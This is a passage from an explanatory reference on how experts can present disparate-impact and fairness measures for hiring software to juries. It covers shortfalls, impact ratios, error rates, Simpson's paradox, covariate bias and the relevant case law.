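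The emotional appeal doesn't depend on whether the number is right. If the correct analysis shows a callback rate falling from 10% to 6%, jurors would find it just as easy to imagine an incorrect fall to 3%, which is more shocking. A good experiment would therefore give some mock jurors a sound WaM analysis and others one with an obvious missing covariate, and compare both with an ordinary statement of the adjusted gap. If the WaM wording made people equally confident in both analyses, courts would have reason to be wary of it.

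## How the candidate measures compare as explanations

Suppose an expert has to tell a jury what the hiring software from the start of this reference did. It selected 56 of 100 applicants from group A and 44 of 100 from group B. For each measure, the table gives a sentence the expert could use. The sentence for the paired test comes from the résumé experiment that varied applicants' names, because a paired test changes one attribute of an application and keeps the rest the same, which nobody can do with past decisions.

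| Measure | What the expert would say | What the sentence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | "The software selected 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points." | Whether the two groups' applicants were alike |
| Impact ratio | "It selected people from group B only 79% as often as people from group A." | How high either rate was, and how many people applied |
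| Shortfall | "At group A's rate, it would have selected 12 more people from group B." | How many people applied |
| Error-rate gap | "In each group, it selected 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified people." | Who decided which people were qualified |
| Covariate-adjusted gap | "If it had treated group B like equally qualified people in group A, it would still have selected 44% of them." | Whether the covariates reflect discrimination |
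| Conditional demographic disparity | "Group B made up 44% of those selected and 56% of those rejected, but 50% of each once we allow for qualifications." | Gaps in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Paired test | "Employers called back 10% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6% of similar applicants with Black-sounding names." | Neutral-looking rules that harm one group |

The shortfall is how many more people from one group the employer would have selected at the other group's rate. Conditional demographic disparity compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of those rejected, among people who are alike in some relevant way. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposed it as standard evidence for European courts. In the example, group B was 40% of both the selected and the rejected among qualified people, and 60% of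 both among unqualified people. There were 100 qualified and 100 unqualified people, so group B's average share was 50% of both the selected and the rejected.

### How jurors could misread them

The shortfall is probably the hardest measure to misunderstand, because it is a number of people. But experts calculate it in two ways. DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* starts from the selection rate for all applicants, which is 50% here. The expected number from group B is then 50, and the shortfall is 6 instead of 12. The shortfall is 12 if we assume that the employer would have made extra offers to group B without taking any away from group A, and 6 if we assume that it would have made the same 100 offers and split them equally. Unless the experts explain these assumptions, they will seem to disagree about the facts. Jurors may also think that the 12 are particular victims, but the shortfall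 can't be used to identify which of group B's 56 rejected applicants would have been selected.

People easily mix up which group's rate goes on top in the impact ratio. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe a company that hires 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants. They write the ratio as 50/20 and give the answer as 0.4, but 50/20 is 2.5 and 20/50 is 0.4.

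Error rates are harder still, because each group has two of them. In *Fairness Metrics*, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) invent a lending model and two groups of borrowers, orange and blue, each with 20 people who would default. According to their table, the model wrongly predicts that 8 of the orange defaulters and 4 of the blue ones will repay, so the false positive rates are 40% and 20%. Their text swaps the two rates. A reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model was more lenient towards the blue group.

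Conditional demographic disparity uses shares that depend on the size of the group. Wachter and colleagues apply it to admissions data from Berkeley, the real case behind the example of the two colleges. Women were 46% of the people rejected but only 32% of the people admitted, so they were admitted at a lower rate than men. Someone who heard only the first figure could think women did better.

Wachter and colleagues found that European courts often ask whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out. This test gives small groups very little protection. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, and its decision harms 10 white employees and all 10 black employees. Black employees are not a majority of those harmed, even though the decision spared 90% of white employees and no black employees. An expert should therefore always give both shares, or preferably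 the selection rates, which most people will find more natural.

### Margins of error

The difference in selection rates has a simple standard error, and the shortfall can use the same one. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-person shortfall runs from −2 to 26 people. For the impact ratio it runs from about 59% to 104%, so with this few applicants there is little reason to care whether the ratio is 79% or 81%.

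*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) deals with this by counting a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 80% and the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors. The example would not count, because its gap is only 1.7 standard errors. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that monitors federal contractors, described a similar policy in 2019. It generally did not pursue a low impact ratio unless the gap was also statistically and practically significant.

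Employers' figures need a margin of error too, so an expert who says only that the error rates "are equal" is claiming too much. The software rejected 20% of qualified people in each group, but there were only 60 qualified people in group A and 40 in group B. The observed gap is zero, but its standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 16 points in either direction.

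Wachter and colleagues propose reporting the size of a disparity instead of a significance test, to avoid a "battle of numbers" between experts and to keep trivial gaps in very large samples from seeming important. Leaving out the test makes sense for very large employers, but most firms that end up in court are much smaller, and a jury that sees only the size of a gap can't tell whether it might be luck. An expert could easily add a confidence interval, which shows both the size of the gap and how uncertain it is.

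A paired test on software can avoid sampling error if the expert reruns every application and the software always gives the same answer to the same input. The expert should report changes in each direction separately. If changing the applicant's sex turns 30 rejections into offers and 30 offers into rejections, the selection rate stays the same even though sex decided 60 outcomes.

### Which legal question each one fits

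Selection rates, and the ratio or shortfall calculated from them, matter mainly at the first stage of a disparate-impact case. Error rates matter mainly later, when the employer defends the practice. Kirat and colleagues write that American plaintiffs, unlike European ones, must identify the specific practice that caused the gap. So if applicants also had to pass an interview, a shortfall for the whole hiring process isn't enough in an American case, because the interviewers may have caused it.

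No measure in the table is a legal test by itself. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises algorithmic fairness researchers for treating the impact ratio as one. The federal guidelines it quotes let agencies consider results over a longer period or from similar employers when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Wachter and colleagues also say conditional demographic disparity can't determine whether a gap is illegal. They leave it to courts to decide how large a gap is too large and which characteristics to allow for.

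Paired tests are better suited to disparate treatment, because they show whether the attribute itself changed the decision. Like counterfactual fairness, they can miss disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the disparate-impact doctrine, the company required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many black employees and had little to do with the work. A paired test that changed only an employee's race would have shown no difference, because the company applied the same rule to everyone.

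### When the simplest measure misleads

Selection rates are the easiest of these figures to explain, but they can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a firm has two departments.

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Department 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Whole firm | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The overall figures look bad for the firm. The gap is 19 percentage points, the impact ratio is 63%, and the shortfall is 19 women. The gap is 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Yet each department hired women at a higher rate than men. Women did worse overall because most of them applied to department 2, which rejects most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

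To adjust for department, an expert can calculate how many women the firm would have hired at the rate it hired men in each department. In department 1, 60% of 20 women is 12. In department 2, 20% of 80 women is 16. The total is 28 of 100 women, or 28%, but the firm actually hired 33%. By this measure, women did 5 percentage points better than men in the same departments.

Conditional demographic disparity reverses in the same way. Women were 39% of the people hired and 58% of those rejected. Adjusting for department changes these shares to 52% and 48%. A similar reversal appears in the real Berkeley data when Wachter and colleagues adjust for department, with women's share at 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

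The adjusted result is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 8.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 points against women to 22 points in their favour. The estimate also depends heavily on the 20 men in department 2. The firm hired four of them, and if it had hired six, the adjusted figure would have favoured men. The expert should therefore say that there is no clear sign of a disadvantage within departments, and should not claim that the firm favours women.

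This example is also unusually easy to adjust because only one covariate matters. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) argues that requiring equal selection rates among similar people works best when a person's claim depends on a single measurable attribute, such as income for a mortgage. With ten covariates, the expert would need a regression, and jurors could no longer check the answer by hand.

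### When the covariate reflects discrimination

The plaintiffs in the two-department case have the same objection as women whom a university steers towards the college that is harder to get into. If the firm sent women to the department that rejects most applicants, adjusting for department would hide the discrimination.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, repeat a similar point by the law professor Ian Ayres about *Griggs*. An expert who compared black and white applicants with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, even though the plaintiffs were challenging the diploma requirement itself. They also mention redlining, in which lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lenders were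 using neighbourhood to discriminate.

Universities have had the same dispute over academic rank. In *Ottaviani v. State University of NY at New Paltz* (1988), women on the faculty claimed discrimination in both rank and salary. If they were right about rank, comparing only men and women of the same rank would have hidden part of the pay gap. They lost. In *Coser v. Moore*, another case against a New York state university, the trial judge found that prior academic rank was related to the job, and the appeals court accepted this. So a court can't assume that a covariate is tainted just because it could be.

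The best reply to the plaintiffs' objection is to test the assignment to departments separately. The U.S. Department of Labor's *2M Employment Activity Data Requirements* tells investigators to examine each step of a selection process using only the people who reached it. In its example, investigators first check whether a diploma requirement excludes one group, then check the test among applicants with diplomas, and finally the interview among those who passed the test.

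In the two-department firm, the first step assigned 80% of men but only 20% of women to department 1. If women had been assigned in the same proportions as men and hired at the women's rates, the firm would have hired 57 of every 100 women (65% of 80 plus 25% of 20). It actually hired 33. Assignment therefore lowered women's overall hiring rate by 24 percentage points, and hiring within departments offset 5 of those points, leaving the overall gap of 19. Under *Connecticut v. Teal*, the firm could not excuse a discriminatory first step by pointing to the second.

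This reply works only if somebody knows how people ended up in each department. The 24 points may have nothing to do with the firm if women chose department 2 freely, but recruiters could have steered them there, and the firm's records may not show it. The federal guidelines partly account for such steering, because they allow a small gap to count as adverse impact if an employer has disproportionately discouraged one group from applying.

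Jung and colleagues propose a different solution for cases where the decision-maker has a clear goal. The analyst uses all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that matters, then compares people from different groups who have the same estimated likelihood. They tried this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, where the outcome was whether a frisk would find a weapon. Before any adjustment, the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Adjusting for everything the police recorded beforehand reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Comparing people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon gave a disparity substantially larger than 1.2, which suggests that the police relied on factors that did not predict weapons well.

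A jury could understand the phrase "people equally likely to do the job well". But in hiring, estimates of that likelihood would have to come only from the people the employer hired, and would repeat any bias in the employer's performance ratings.

### The dispute over simplicity

Matloff considers it imperative that judges and jurors can grasp a fairness measure intuitively, and there is good reason to agree. Jurors who can't follow a measure have to trust one of the experts or use their own idea of fairness, as half the participants in Saha and colleagues' second survey did at least partly. The parties also can't easily challenge a number they don't understand, and the loser is unlikely to accept a verdict based on it.

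The opposing view is that choosing a single number for its clarity can settle a question of values without anyone noticing. Kirat and colleagues argue that choosing a fairness measure is a social choice as well as a technical one. The law sometimes determines that choice. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) gives the example that the EU's Court of Justice has allowed flexible quotas but not strict ones. But it finds that the law is often less clear, which leaves the social choice to whoever picks the measure.

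Matloff quotes a formula from research on credit scoring that adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, drops any minus sign from the total, and halves it. Matloff objects that most jurors would find the formula difficult to understand, but it would be worse if an expert simply announced the result. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was 21.4 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and the false negative rate was 19.7 points lower. These gaps nearly cancel out, so the formula gives a disparity of less than 1 point. Jurors would easily understand that figure, but they wouldn't learn from it about the two large gaps that people were arguing about.

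Simplicity is also a poor standard for choosing a measure, though a good one for wording it, because two measures can be equally simple. In the hiring example, "12 more people from group B" and "80% of the qualified people in each group" are both correct and easy to say, but they support opposite sides because they reflect different views of what the employer owes its applicants.

Lawyers may have chosen the measure before the trial begins. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), litigants often press experts for work well short of the best statistical practice, and a straightforward analysis can look compelling in court when people outside it would want more detail and alternatives. Kaye and Stern want experts to disclose every comparison they made. They cite a panel that thought it improper for lawyers to hide unwelcome analyses by consulting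 several experts in turn without telling the last about the others.

### Showing several measures

A court could instead see a small set of measures. OFCCP said in 2020 that no single measure of practical significance suits every employment decision. It listed the shortfall, the impact ratio and the odds ratio among those it had used. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) examines hiring software one decision at a time, but it also compares groups, using the impact ratio, the difference in selection rates, and the difference in the share of qualified people selected.

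For the two-department firm, three sentences would be enough:

- The firm hired 52% of the men and 33% of the women.
- Within each department, it hired women slightly more often than men, but the difference could easily be due to chance.
- 80% of the men, but only 20% of the women, were in the department that hired most of its applicants.

Someone would probably blame the firm after hearing only the first sentence, or clear it after hearing only the second. A jury that hears all three can see that the case depends on how people ended up in each department, and jurors are used to deciding that kind of question about evidence.

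Presenting several measures gives people more to understand, and participants in Saha and colleagues' second survey struggled with just one rule. Jurors might also pick whichever number suits the verdict they already prefer. Each side also has a reason to keep adding measures until one helps its case.

Combining the measures into one score would only bring back the problem with the credit formula. A judge could make separate measures easier to handle by having the parties agree on two or three before they see the results, and by requiring both experts to work from the same table of counts. A longer list would be easier for a judge sitting without a jury, who can reread the table and question the experts again before ruling.
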